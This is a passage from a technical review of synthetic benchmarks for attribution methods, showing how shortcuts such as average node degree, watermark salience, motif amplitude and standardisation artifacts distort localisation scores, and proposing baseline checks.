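- **HouseColors:** at least one green house in class 1 and at least one blue house in class 0.

In three of the four, the average degree separates the classes perfectly.

| Dataset | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
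|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | 2 | 2.08 |
| BA2grid | 1.87 to 1.93 | 2.20 to 2.40 |
| GridHouse | 2.06 to 2.30 | 2.34 to 2.50 |
| HouseColors | 2.03 to 2.35 | 2.03 to 2.35 |

Counting edges explains these numbers. A house is a square with a triangular roof, so it has six edges, while a five-node cycle has five. Suppose the random part is a tree with 20 nodes and 19 edges, joined to the motif by one more edge. The graph with a cycle then has 25 edges on 25 nodes, and the graph with a house has 26. Each edge adds 1 to the degree of two nodes, so the average degrees are 50/25 = 2 and 52/25 = 2.08.

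In GridHouse the separation depends on the range of graph sizes. By the same count, a graph with N nodes has an average degree of 2 + 6/N if it contains only a grid and 2 + 10/N if it contains both motifs. The ranges in the table fit graphs of about 20 to 30 nodes, for which the two ranges are close but do not overlap. A 40-node graph with both motifs would have an average degree of 2.25, so including graphs of that size would make the ranges overlap.

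Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of message-passing network, in which every node repeatedly updates a vector of numbers by combining it with its neighbours' vectors. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) and GraphConv are convolutional, so each round of updates is a separate layer with its own trained weights. The Graph Echo State Network (GESN) is recursive and repeats the same update with fixed random weights. Training adjusts only its final step, which turns the result into a class. The best network of each kind classified every training, validation and test graph correctly.

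They then scored attributions by AUROC against two masks, one containing the motif's nodes and the other containing the high-degree nodes, which pull the average up. The cut-off for high degree is more than three edges in this paper and three or more in the group's later papers. The table gives the scores for integrated gradients (IG) and class activation maps (CAM).

| Dataset | Network | IG, motif mask | IG, degree mask | CAM, motif mask | CAM, degree mask |
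|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motif | GESN | 0.776 | 1.0 | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| BA2Motif | GIN | 1.0 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| BA2Motif | GraphConv | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.808 | 1.0 | 0.806 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.863 | 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| BA2grid | GraphConv | 0.904 | 0.952 | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.777 | 0.987 | 0.696 | 1.0 |
| GridHouse | GIN | 0.834 | 1.0 | 0.903 | 0.847 |
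| GridHouse | GraphConv | 0.823 | 1.0 | 0.953 | 0.9 |

The contrast is sharpest on BA2Motif. For GESN, the recursive network, integrated gradients score 0.776 against the motif mask and 1.0 against the degree mask. For GIN, they score 1.0 against the motif mask and 0.412 against the degree mask. Someone who had only the motif mask would conclude that integrated gradients work well on GIN and much less well on GESN.

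A rule that classifies a graph by whether its average degree exceeds a threshold c can produce the scores for GESN. The average degree exceeds c exactly when the sum of d_v − c over all nodes is positive, where d_v is the degree of node v. A network that adds up one number per node can therefore apply the rule without finding a house. The class activation map for this rule gives each node the value d_v − c, which ranks nodes by degree, so its AUROC against the degree mask is 1.

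Ranking nodes by degree also does quite well against the motif mask. It should give an AUROC of roughly 0.8 for the house, because every node of a house has at least two edges, while about two thirds of the nodes in a large random tree of this type have only one. The AUROC of about 0.77 for GESN is therefore close to what a method would score if it correctly described a network that only used degrees, even though it looks like partial success in finding the motif.

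On HouseColors, where the degree ranges are identical, integrated gradients and class activation maps score at least 0.947 for all three networks. This fits the view that the degree shortcut causes the lower scores elsewhere. But HouseColors is an imperfect control because it is also the only dataset whose nodes carry informative features. The other three give every node the same input, and a green or blue node is easier to single out than a node defined only by its edges.

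### What the graph results prove

The ranges of average degree prove, without any attribution method, that at least two rules solve three of the datasets perfectly. A threshold of 2.04 on average degree classifies every BA2Motif graph correctly, so an accuracy of 1 can't show that a network detects houses.

It is less certain which rule each network learned. Fontanesi and colleagues infer it from attributions, which such benchmarks are supposed to test. In four of the nine combinations of network and dataset (GIN and GraphConv on both BA2grid and GridHouse), integrated gradients agree better with the degree mask, while class activation maps agree better with the motif mask. If the network follows one of these two rules, at least one method must be misleading in each of these four cases.

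Fontanesi and colleagues blame integrated gradients. They suggest that when every node has the same uninformative input, the gradient is largest at well-connected nodes because these influence the output most. This is plausible but doesn't always happen, as the score of 0.412 for GIN on BA2Motif shows. They also conclude that the convolutional networks prefer the motif, but on BA2Motif both methods fit the degree mask better for GraphConv.

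A third method, GNNExplainer, searches for the part of a graph that best preserves the network's prediction. Most of its scores were closer to those of random attributions than to the other two methods' scores, so Fontanesi and colleagues dropped it as unreliable before computing scores against the degree mask. They had therefore judged it against the wrong mask for the networks that used degrees.

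The evidence is strongest for GESN, where both methods indicate that it uses node degrees on all three datasets. But even a perfect score against the degree mask only means that all the high-degree nodes rank above the rest, so the network could be using the average degree, the number of nodes with three edges or some other function of the degrees.

*Relating explanations with the inductive biases of Deep Graph Networks*, the group's next paper, provides firmer evidence for convolutional networks. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda varied the number of layers from one to five and kept every configuration with cross-validation accuracy above 90%. They also added Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation (PNA), a network that explicitly scales its messages by node degree. This time they used only class activation maps. The table shows the average AUROC on BA2Motif.

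| Network and mask | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, motif | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| GIN, degree | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GraphConv, motif | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GraphConv, degree | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| PNA, motif | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| PNA, degree | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

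The one-layer column matters most because we can tell what those networks use without trusting any attribution. With constant inputs, a node in a one-layer GIN receives the same message from each neighbour, so its output depends only on its degree, the number of neighbours it has. A network that classifies the graphs accurately must therefore be using degrees. For these networks, class activation maps score 1.00 against the degree mask and 0.78 against the motif mask. The attribution is faithful, but it scores lower against the motif mask because that mask describes something the network doesn't use.

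With more layers, information travels further and the attributions shift towards the motif. This shift happens at a greater depth in GraphConv than in GIN, which could explain why GraphConv's scores on BA2Motif in the first paper are odd and close to the averages for two-layer GraphConv networks.

Training can also affect which mask fits a network. On BA2Motif, two-layer GIN networks fit the degree mask better when their weights were small and the motif mask better when their weights were large. Two networks with the same depth and similar accuracy may therefore need different masks. Weight size made no difference among one-layer networks, as we would expect if they can use only degrees.

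Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda summarize this work in *Exposing Inductive Biases of Deep Graph Networks through Explainable AI* and warn that an attribution method may score poorly because the benchmark has the wrong mask. They chose class activation maps because these gave more stable results than GNNExplainer or integrated gradients. Stability is a reasonable practical criterion, but a stable method can still be wrong. A later extension, *Bridging XAI and spectral analysis* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025), includes chemical datasets and finds that architectures lie on a continuum between using local connections and using larger structures, so real data may not offer a clear choice between two masks.

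The concern that a motif may not match what a network uses to make its predictions predates the degree result. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) studied BA-Shapes, a graph with 80 attached houses in which a network classifies each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. They fed a trained network various fragments around a node and measured the entropy of its prediction, which is low when the network is confident. For left-shoulder nodes, the house's square or triangle alone nearly always led to the right class, with entropy about as low as for the whole house.

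Himmelhuber and colleagues propose searching for the best fragment for each trained network and using it as the mask. This would adapt the mask to the model, which a fixed motif can't do. But the search relies on the network's response to incomplete graphs, which were not in its training data.

The Pisa group has since built benchmarks from real molecules. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks via Weisfeiler–Leman coloring*, restate the finding about multiple valid explanations as a flaw of synthetic graph benchmarks. Their procedure labels each node by the pattern of its surroundings, looks for a pattern that is much more common in one class, and discards the graphs that break the association, so that the pattern separates the classes perfectly. That pattern becomes the mask. They built 15 datasets with this procedure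 and provide a way to generate more than 2,000 others.

This ensures that a sufficiently expressive message-passing network can detect the pattern, but not that the network will use it, because the procedure doesn't check whether another pattern, or a simple count of atoms or bonds, also separates the remaining graphs. Fontanesi and colleagues call their masks proxies for the ground truth, which seems accurate.

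### Methods that mark whatever stands out

In the graph case, faithful attributions lose points. The opposite error is to give points to a method that marks the planted feature because it is bright, large or sharp-edged, whether or not the classifier uses it.

The best-known success of attribution methods may involve this error. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output backwards through its layers, to a classifier of horses and cars. The resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly in one class, and the researchers credited LRP with revealing a shortcut. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

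They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark covers part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version it appears on half of the pictures in each class, and in the third version it doesn't appear at all. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table shows how well the networks told cats from dogs, as AUROC in percent. (Here AUROC measures classification and not agreement with a mask.)

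| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | No watermarks in test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded data used the watermark, since they lost 13 points when it no longer indicated the class. The networks trained on balanced data did about equally well in every test. An attribution method that reveals shortcuts should therefore give the watermark much more weight in the first group.

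Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, deconvolution and two variants of LRP. They took the absolute value of each attribution and divided the average inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the area gets no special weight. They computed the ratio for each test image with and without the watermark.

The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, for all five methods and all three kinds of training. Across all the networks, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison of only confounded and balanced training, the kind of training explained 2% or 3%. The ratio was slightly higher after confounded training for every method, a statistically significant difference but far too small to identify a network that used the shortcut.

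Two baselines that don't use a network gave similar results. The presence of a watermark explained 39% of the variation in the ratios for a standard edge-detection filter and 51% for the brightness of the picture.

Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. For GradientSHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermark now lowered the weight of the area instead of raising it. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal for networks trained with watermarks. Methods that multiply by the input can be expected to do this if their baseline is zero, for the same reason that gradient times input favours a raised window. Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still gave the watermark extra weight, which suggests they respond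 more to edges.

A second experiment varied the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. The networks again learned the shortcut, and their AUROC dropped from 96.8% to 64.3% when lightness no longer indicated the class. For every attribution method except deconvolution, the weight given to the lightness channel followed the lightness of the test picture, regardless of how the network was trained.

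Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend much more on salience, meaning how strongly something stands out in the image, than on what the network has learned. Their comparison of confounded and balanced training supports this. The evidence from networks trained without watermarks is weaker. The watermark received even more attribution in these networks than in the others, but the table shows that they classified less well when it was present. The watermark evidently affected their output, so some of that attribution may be correct.

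The experiment's design has other limits. It used the absolute values of attributions, so it can't show whether signed attributions would have separated the two kinds of training better. A network trained on balanced data might also use the watermark to subtract its effect from the pixels beneath it, which would make the watermark a suppressor variable. Clark and colleagues tested one type of convolutional network with each method's default settings, so the percentages may differ for other architectures or settings.

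In a benchmark, a conspicuous planted feature can therefore produce good localisation scores on its own. Clark and colleagues give the example of artificial lesions in medical images and recommend features that blend into their surroundings. A benchmark that followed their own design would also score the edge filter alongside the attribution methods, which is an easy precaution. If a method doesn't beat the filter, its score is no evidence that it depends on the network.

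### Raising the amplitude of a motif

*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a related comparison for time series. It introduces an attribution method that divides a series into segments resembling learned patterns and estimates each segment's contribution to the prediction. The paper tests the method with a transformer classifier on pairs of synthetic datasets with planted motifs. In one dataset of each pair, the motif has the same amplitude as the surrounding wave, and in the other its amplitude is higher. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for one pair.

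| Method | Equal amplitude (MCC-E) | Raised amplitude (MCC-H) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Dynamask | 0.325 | 0.351 |
| WinIT | 0.168 | 0.148 |
| CoRTX | 0.476 | 0.620 |
| MILLET | 0.173 | 0.302 |
| TimeX | 0.369 | 0.444 |
| TimeX++ | 0.368 | 0.639 |
| ShapeX | 0.641 | 0.811 |

Huang and colleagues point to the rise in the scores of TimeX and its successor TimeX++, and suggest that these methods tend to mark outliers. The score of ShapeX, which they describe as stable, also rises, by 0.17, more than twice the rise for TimeX. The relative gains are 27% for ShapeX, 20% for TimeX and 74% for TimeX++. Of the eight methods in the table, only WinIT does worse with the raised motif. In the second pair of datasets, the score of integrated gradients more than doubles, from 0.147 to 0.310.

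Other numbers give the outlier explanation some support. For TimeX on the first pair, precision averaged over thresholds rises from 0.32 to 0.67, while average recall falls from 0.63 to 0.36. This would happen if the method concentrated on a few extreme points inside the motif. TimeX++ doesn't show this pattern, since its precision and recall both rise.

The comparison can't establish why a score rises with amplitude, because raising the amplitude may also change the classifier. Each dataset has its own trained transformer, and a motif that stands out is easier to learn. The transformer might therefore rely on it more completely, and a faithful method would then score higher too. The mean-threshold example shows that the score can also rise when the classifier stays the same. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to measure independently how much each transformer relies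 on the motif.

The results show that the ranking of methods depends on the choice of amplitudes, which designers often make casually. With equal amplitudes, TimeX++ scores almost the same as TimeX and integrated gradients and well below CoRTX. With raised amplitudes, it scores higher than all three.

### Networks that supply their own explanations

Building the explanation into the classifier might avoid these problems. In a self-explaining graph network, an extractor selects a piece of the input graph, and a classifier predicts the class from that piece. The selected piece is the explanation, and it seems that it must be faithful because the classifier receives nothing else.

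Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show that a network's explanation can omit the nodes that decided its prediction. In their simplest example, each graph has red and blue nodes, and the class depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are unrelated to the class. The extractor can compare the number of red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if blue is more common and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts one class when it receives violet and the other when it receives green. The network is always right, but its explanation contains only a node that appears in every graph, and none of the red and blue nodes that determined the prediction.

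The extractor has in effect classified the graph itself and encoded the class in its selection. Azzolin and colleagues prove that for five published designs, a network of this kind can achieve the lowest possible expected loss. The proof assumes that the graph fully determines the class, that the extractor makes clear-cut selections, and that every graph contains a distinct recurring node for each class. Training with these losses therefore doesn't favor a meaningful explanation over one that only encodes the class. The theorem doesn't establish how often networks will learn such an encoding.

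To test whether this happens in practice, they trained networks with the usual losses and chose settings that favour small explanations. On the red and blue graphs, a design called SMGNN reached 98.9% accuracy while highlighting green and violet nodes. On handwritten digits converted into graphs of image regions, SMGNN reached 86.8% accuracy but highlighted background regions, with an AUROC of 0.43 against the digit's mask. Another design, GSAT, reached 94.7% accuracy on the same data and highlighted the digit, with an AUROC of 0.83.

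SMGNN's low score against the mask is a useful warning here, but SMGNN would also have scored low if it had used an artifact in the background and its explanations had faithfully shown this. Azzolin and colleagues therefore tested the explanations separately. They kept each explanation, restored different parts of the rest of the graph, and checked whether the prediction changed. If it did, the explanation had left out something the prediction depends on. This test rejected 99.5% of SMGNN's explanations for the digits and 2.4% of GSAT's.

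The test may reject a faithful explanation, because partly restored graphs can be unlike anything in the training data. It also can't detect an explanation that contains too much. On a dataset of sentences, GSAT returned the entire graph, and the test rejected none of its explanations.

A good match with the mask doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. In a further experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained self-explaining networks to produce explanations close to what people would expect. The networks did so while also relying on attributes that the explanations omitted. Their explanations would have received high localisation scores, but the experiment doesn't show how common such networks are, because the researchers trained for this outcome.

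## Checking the data before training

A localisation score can't distinguish an attribution that correctly shows a shortcut from a bad attribution, but a benchmark's designer can look for shortcuts before training the network to be explained. The designer knows the generator's settings and can generate as many examples as a check needs. A short calculation reveals many artifacts. To look for others, the designer can train simple classifiers without access to the planted feature and see whether they beat chance.

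### Calculating what a statistic reveals

Take a class-wise statistic such as the mean of a series, and suppose it is roughly normal in each class, with means μ₀ and μ₁ and standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁. A threshold between the two means has the same error rate in both classes if it lies the same number of standard deviations from each. That number is the distance between the means divided by the sum of the standard deviations, so the accuracy is

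Φ(|μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀ + σ₁))

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With balanced classes and equal standard deviations, no other rule based on this statistic does better. If the standard deviations differ, another rule might, so the result is a lower bound on what the statistic reveals.

The bound can be very loose. If the classes differ only in how noisy the background is, the series mean is the same on average in both, and the formula gives 50%. The designer then has to apply the formula to the variance of each series instead. For T independent noise values with variance σ², the sample variance has mean σ² and standard deviation about σ²·√(2/T).

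The table applies the formula to class differences that affect a whole series. Each series is independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first class.

| Difference in the second class | Accuracy, 150 steps | Accuracy, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step higher by 0.1 | 73% | 94% |
| Every step higher by 0.2 | 89% | 99.9% |
| Noise standard deviation 1.1 | 79% | 98% |
| Noise standard deviation 1.2 | 94% | over 99.9% |

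An offset of a tenth of a standard deviation is too small to notice in a plot, but a classifier can use it to identify the class of a 1,000-step series 94% of the time. Such an artifact is more useful to a classifier in longer series because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of steps.

A network can also combine statistics, so several weak artifacts can add up to a strong shortcut. For example, two independent statistics that each give 84% accuracy give 92% together. If a statistic is far from normally distributed, or the background has a complicated structure, simulation is easier than algebra. The designer generates 10,000 examples per class, computes the statistic for each example and finds the threshold that best separates the classes.

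### A level shift of two lengths

The Length-Level dataset of Baer and colleagues suits this calculation because its generator is simple. In this dataset, a level shift of height 2 lasts 30 of the 150 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. Baer and colleagues chose their amplitudes to keep the features detectable without making the classes trivially separable.

Before any further processing, the mean of a series is about 0.4 in class 0 and 0.8 in class 1, the same as in the dataset whose shifts differ in height. The noise gives it a standard deviation of 1/√150 = 0.082 in both. The accuracy of a threshold at 0.6 is therefore

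Φ(0.4 / 0.163) = Φ(2.45) = 99.3%

and the rule would work equally well with the steps in any order.

The usual remedy is to standardise (z-score) each series by subtracting its mean from every step and dividing the result by its standard deviation. Every series then has mean 0 and variance 1, so a classifier that receives only those two numbers cannot tell the classes apart.

Standardising subtracts the mean from the whole series, including the steps outside the mask. If the shift of 2 covers a fraction p of the steps, the mean is 2p and the variance is 1 + 4p(1 − p), where the 1 comes from the noise and the rest from the difference between the two levels. The mean of the steps outside the mask moves from 0 to −2p/√(1 + 4p(1 − p)).

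| | Class 0 (30 raised steps) | Class 1 (60 raised steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the series before | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation before | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| Background level before | 0 | 0 |
| Background level after | −0.31 | −0.57 |
| Level inside the window after | 1.25 | 0.86 |

Before standardisation, values at steps outside the mask have the same distribution in both classes. Afterwards, their average is −0.31 in one class and −0.57 in the other. Classifying a series from a single unmasked step gives the correct class about 57% of the time, but using the average of 30 such steps gives it about 86% of the time. Using the average of 90, the number of unmasked steps in a class 1 series, gives it more than 99% of the time. These numbers all follow from the generator's settings and are not findings of Baer and colleagues.

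Features that average to zero have a similar effect. In the corresponding sine-wave dataset, the wave has amplitude 2 and adds 0.4 to the variance of a series in class 0 and 0.8 in class 1. Dividing each series by its standard deviation shrinks the standard deviation of the background noise to 0.85 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. The background level stays at zero, but a classifier that measures the variance of 90 unmasked steps would be right more than 80% of the time.

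This only applies if Baer and colleagues standardised each series separately. They write that all "instances" undergo standardisation and that replacing a value with zero amounts to replacing it with the sample mean. Both remarks suggest that they used each series' own mean, though neither confirms it. Baer's later software, xaitimesynth, offers indirect support. Its *Data Structure* page shows a dataset built without specifying any normalisation, and the settings stored with the data still list z-scoring, so z-scoring is the default. Users of the package may therefore standardise a dataset without choosing to.

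Alternatively, they may have normalised the whole dataset with one mean and one standard deviation. That would preserve the difference in series means, so a threshold on the mean would still be 99.3% accurate. Under either procedure, Length-Level can be solved without recognising a level shift as such.

### How attribution methods scored on Length-Level

Baer and colleagues had eight datasets, one for each combination of four features and two kinds of class difference. Each dataset had 1,000 training, 300 validation and 300 test series. They trained two convolutional networks, a ResNet and an InceptionTime, on each dataset and applied three attribution methods: gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. Test accuracy was at least 90% in every case except InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitude, where it was 72%.

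The table gives the average AUC-PR′ on Length-Level, where both networks were perfectly accurate.

| Network | Method | Class 0 (30 raised steps) | Class 1 (60 raised steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Gradients | 0.190 | 0.483 |
| ResNet | Integrated gradients | 0.038 | −0.101 |
| ResNet | Occlusion | 0.102 | −0.038 |
| InceptionTime | Gradients | 0.033 | −0.002 |
| InceptionTime | Integrated gradients | 0.147 | −0.101 |
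| InceptionTime | Occlusion | 0.025 | −0.183 |

For a window of 60 steps out of 150, the worst possible ranking, which puts every unmasked step above every masked one, would score about −0.28. Integrated gradients scored −0.101, more than a third of the way from chance to that worst score.

Baer and colleagues also computed a score that doesn't need a mask. The degradation score measures how quickly a network loses confidence when an experimenter overwrites its input. It uses two orders of replacement, starting either with the steps that the attribution ranks highest or with those it ranks lowest. After each replacement, the experimenter records the network's confidence in its original class. The degradation score is the average of

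confidence after replacing the lowest-ranked steps − confidence after replacing the highest-ranked steps

and lies between −1 and 1. If two replacements lower the confidence to 0.6 and 0.3 in one order but leave it at 0.9 in the other, the score is (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45. A positive score means that the highly ranked steps mattered more to the network. Baer and colleagues replaced as many steps as the planted window contained, either with zeros or with fresh noise.

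AUC-PR′ and the degradation score were expected to agree, since steps that reveal the class should also be the ones the network needs. Instead, AUC-PR′ was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, and the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. Correlations between the two scores across individual series ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. One of the clearest contradictions is on Length-Level, where gradients for the ResNet had the highest AUC-PR′ in the table (0.483 for class 1) but a degradation score of about −0.14 for the same class. This negative score means that overwriting the steps ranked highest hurt the network less than overwriting those ranked lowest.

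Baer and colleagues suggest reliance on change points as the explanation. This could easily lower a score, but it does not as easily explain a score well below zero, because an attribution that marked two edges and was random elsewhere should score close to chance.

A network might also rely on the background level, which Baer and colleagues didn't test. Suppose they standardised each series and the network recognises class 1 by its lower background. The unmasked steps are then below zero on average, and their low values count towards class 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and occlusion would give these steps positive attributions, and the score against the mask would be negative. In class 0, the same steps count against the predicted class and receive negative attributions, so the window would rank above them. The table is consistent with this explanation, since all four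 class 1 scores for these two methods are negative and all four class 0 scores are positive.

The ResNet's gradients for class 1 also fit this explanation. Raising the background lowers the class 1 score, so the gradient is negative at unmasked steps and the window ranks highest. But the network relies on the background, which would explain why a good AUC-PR′ occurs with a negative degradation score. The gradients for class 0 fit less well. They should score below chance, and the ResNet's score 0.190. InceptionTime's gradients are close to chance in both classes.

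This evidence is circumstantial. Random attributions can average slightly above zero on this metric, as in xaitimesynth's example, so scores of 0.025 and 0.038 mean little. For integrated gradients in class 1, the degradation score is negative when the replacement is noise and positive when it is zeros, for both networks. Overwriting part of a 60-step shift can also make it look like a 30-step shift, while overwriting a 30-step shift with noise is unlikely to produce a longer one. Confidence in class 1 may therefore drop more easily, regardless of the attribution.

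Baer and colleagues argue that because their networks are highly accurate, the differences between classes must come from the attribution or perturbation methods and not from the classifier. High accuracy does rule out a classifier that neglects one class, but a classifier that reached high accuracy by using the background level would produce class differences even if every attribution were faithful.

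### Baselines without access to the planted feature

A calculation only covers statistics the designer has thought of. Training a classifier on a restricted version of the data is a broader test, because the classifier can find a useful combination by itself. A statistic-only baseline receives a few summary numbers per example. Other baselines receive the example with the intended feature, or at least its shape, removed.

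| Input to the baseline | What remains in it | What high accuracy means |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | Overall level and spread | Two numbers reveal the class |
| Quantiles, or the series in shuffled order | All the values, but not their order | The class doesn't depend on the shape of the feature |
| Strength of each frequency | Repeating patterns, but not their position | Locating the feature is unnecessary |
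| Steps outside the mask | Background after all processing | The mask omits some of the class information |

The choice depends on what the designer wants the benchmark to test. If the planted feature is a distinctive shape, a classifier should fail on shuffled series. If the feature is a level shift, shuffling preserves the raised values, so success doesn't imply an unintended artifact. It does mean that accuracy alone no longer shows that the classifier uses a localised feature. Success with only the unmasked steps is more serious because it contradicts the premise that the planted feature is the only class information.

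For graphs, the obvious numbers to include are the node count, edge count and average degree. These would have exposed the three datasets that Fontanesi and colleagues found to be separable. For data from a production chain, the number to include may describe the file rather than its content, such as the duration of silence in the speech recordings.

A background-only baseline should use the same number of steps from each series, because feeding in every unmasked step would reveal the length of the window, which is the class in Length-Level. A 60-step window in a 150-step series always leaves at least 45 consecutive steps on one side, so the designer can cut 45 background steps from every standardised series. A classifier given only the average of those steps should identify the class about 93% of the time. The steps also have to come from the finished series, not from the background that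 xaitimesynth stores separately for each example. The classifier receives the combined series after normalisation, and an artifact that enters at that stage may not appear in the stored background.

Shuffled series can still contain information about the class after standardisation. In Length-Level, a minority of steps is raised, which skews the distribution of values, and the skew is larger when fewer steps are raised. The skewness is about 0.37 for 30 raised steps and 0.14 for 60. A threshold between these values would classify about 75% of series correctly, even though every series has the same mean and variance.

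Such simple inputs can be enough to classify some real datasets. In *Never a Dull Moment*, Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023) trained a linear classifier on only the mean and standard deviation of each series, for each of the 128 problems in the standard UEA/UCR archive of time-series classification. It beat chance on 69 problems and reached 100% accuracy on two. One of these two uses the hand positions of actors pointing a gun to distinguish a young actor from an old one. The younger actor was shorter and had shorter arms, which lowered both the mean and the standard deviation. The other uses voltage recordings from a circuit connected to a feeding insect, and each class has its own average voltage.

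These problems have no planted feature, so nothing in them is a generation artifact. More informative features also improved accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points across 124 of the problems. But on 45 of those 124, the features made no statistically detectable difference, even though researchers usually test methods meant to recognise temporal patterns on this archive.

Standardising every series removes class differences in mean and variance, and Henderson and colleagues point out that it would have reduced their baseline to chance on every problem. In *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, Henderson and Fulcher (2026) standardised every series before comparing six software packages that compute time-series features. They included a baseline of 101 quantiles, which ignores the order of the steps. It outperformed all six packages on four of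 124 problems, so the shape of the distribution still carried useful class information after standardisation.

Their archive also includes a dataset that was standardised incorrectly. In ECG200, a set of heart recordings, the sum of squares of a series classifies the data perfectly, though correct standardisation would have made this sum the same for every series. A designer who has standardised a dataset should therefore still run the baseline that ought to fail, since it takes almost no effort and would catch such an error.

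Henderson and Fulcher's other baseline uses 200 Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and phase of 100 frequencies. It is a good reference for classification accuracy but would be a poor way to withhold a planted feature from a classifier, because strength and phase together determine a 150-step series completely, including the feature's location. To withhold the feature, the designer should drop the phases.

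### Judging a baseline against chance

It is easier to tell whether a baseline beats chance on a synthetic benchmark than on real data, because the designer can generate a large new test set. With two balanced classes and 300 test series, the accuracy of a baseline that has learned nothing varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, and it will exceed 54.7% about one time in 20. With 10,000 test series, that threshold drops to 50.8%.

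On real data, Henderson and colleagues had to reuse the series they had, so they split each archive problem into training and test data in 30 different ways and compared the resulting accuracies with chance. Because such splits overlap, an ordinary t-test would overstate the certainty of a comparison between two classifiers, so they used a corrected version for those comparisons. For a separate dataset of brain scans, they trained on shuffled class labels 1,000 times to estimate the accuracies to expect when the input has no relation to the class. A designer with a fixed dataset and no working generator can do the same.

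Trying many baselines also requires a stricter limit. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In the brain-scan study, Henderson and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests.

The size of the baseline's accuracy matters more than its statistical significance. With a large enough test set, 51% is significantly above chance, but it can't explain a network's 99% accuracy, while a baseline of 97% can explain nearly all of it. At an intermediate baseline such as 75%, the network may well rely on the planted feature for most examples and still give some weight to the artifact, which a faithful attribution would then reflect.

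A baseline at chance is harder to interpret, because the data may contain no shortcut of that kind, or the baseline may have had too few training examples or too simple a classifier. For example, a linear classifier that receives the mean of each series can't use it to separate the classes if the means for one class lie on both sides of those for the other. The designer can test a baseline by adding a known artifact to the data and checking whether the baseline detects it. On 150-step series of independent noise, adding 0.1 to every value in one class should raise the accuracy of a baseline that receives the mean to about 73%.

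Even a working baseline can miss class differences that its features don't measure. In Henderson and Fulcher's comparison, the packages had similar accuracy on most problems, but Kats reached only 65.7% on SyntheticControl, where the others averaged 98.1%. Its features include how well a straight line fits a series but not the line's slope, which distinguishes the classes. On TwoPatterns, a simulated dataset in which two successive steps go up or down, Kats reached 55.1% and the others averaged 87.8%. The overall slope was again among the features that helped the other packages, although the designers had defined the classes by the order and direction of two local events. Using only Kats as a baseline would have made both datasets look considerably harder to solve with summary statistics than they are.

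### Benchmarks that sorting by variance could solve

Research on causal discovery went through this sequence, from an unnoticed artifact to a standard remedy that removed only part of it. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer from data which variables cause which. Since the true causes are rarely known for real data, researchers test the algorithms on simulations. They draw a random graph whose arrows point from causes to effects without forming a loop, give each arrow a random weight, and generate each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. The graph then serves as the recorded answer, as a mask does in an attribution benchmark.

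Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that the variances of the variables often give the answer away. Their smallest example has two variables, A and B, with

A = N_A and B = w·A + N_B

where N_A and N_B are independent noise. The variance of B is w²·Var(N_A) + Var(N_B). If the noise in B is at least as large as the noise in A, B has the larger variance for any weight other than zero. Even when it is smaller, B has the larger variance if w is above 1 or below −1.

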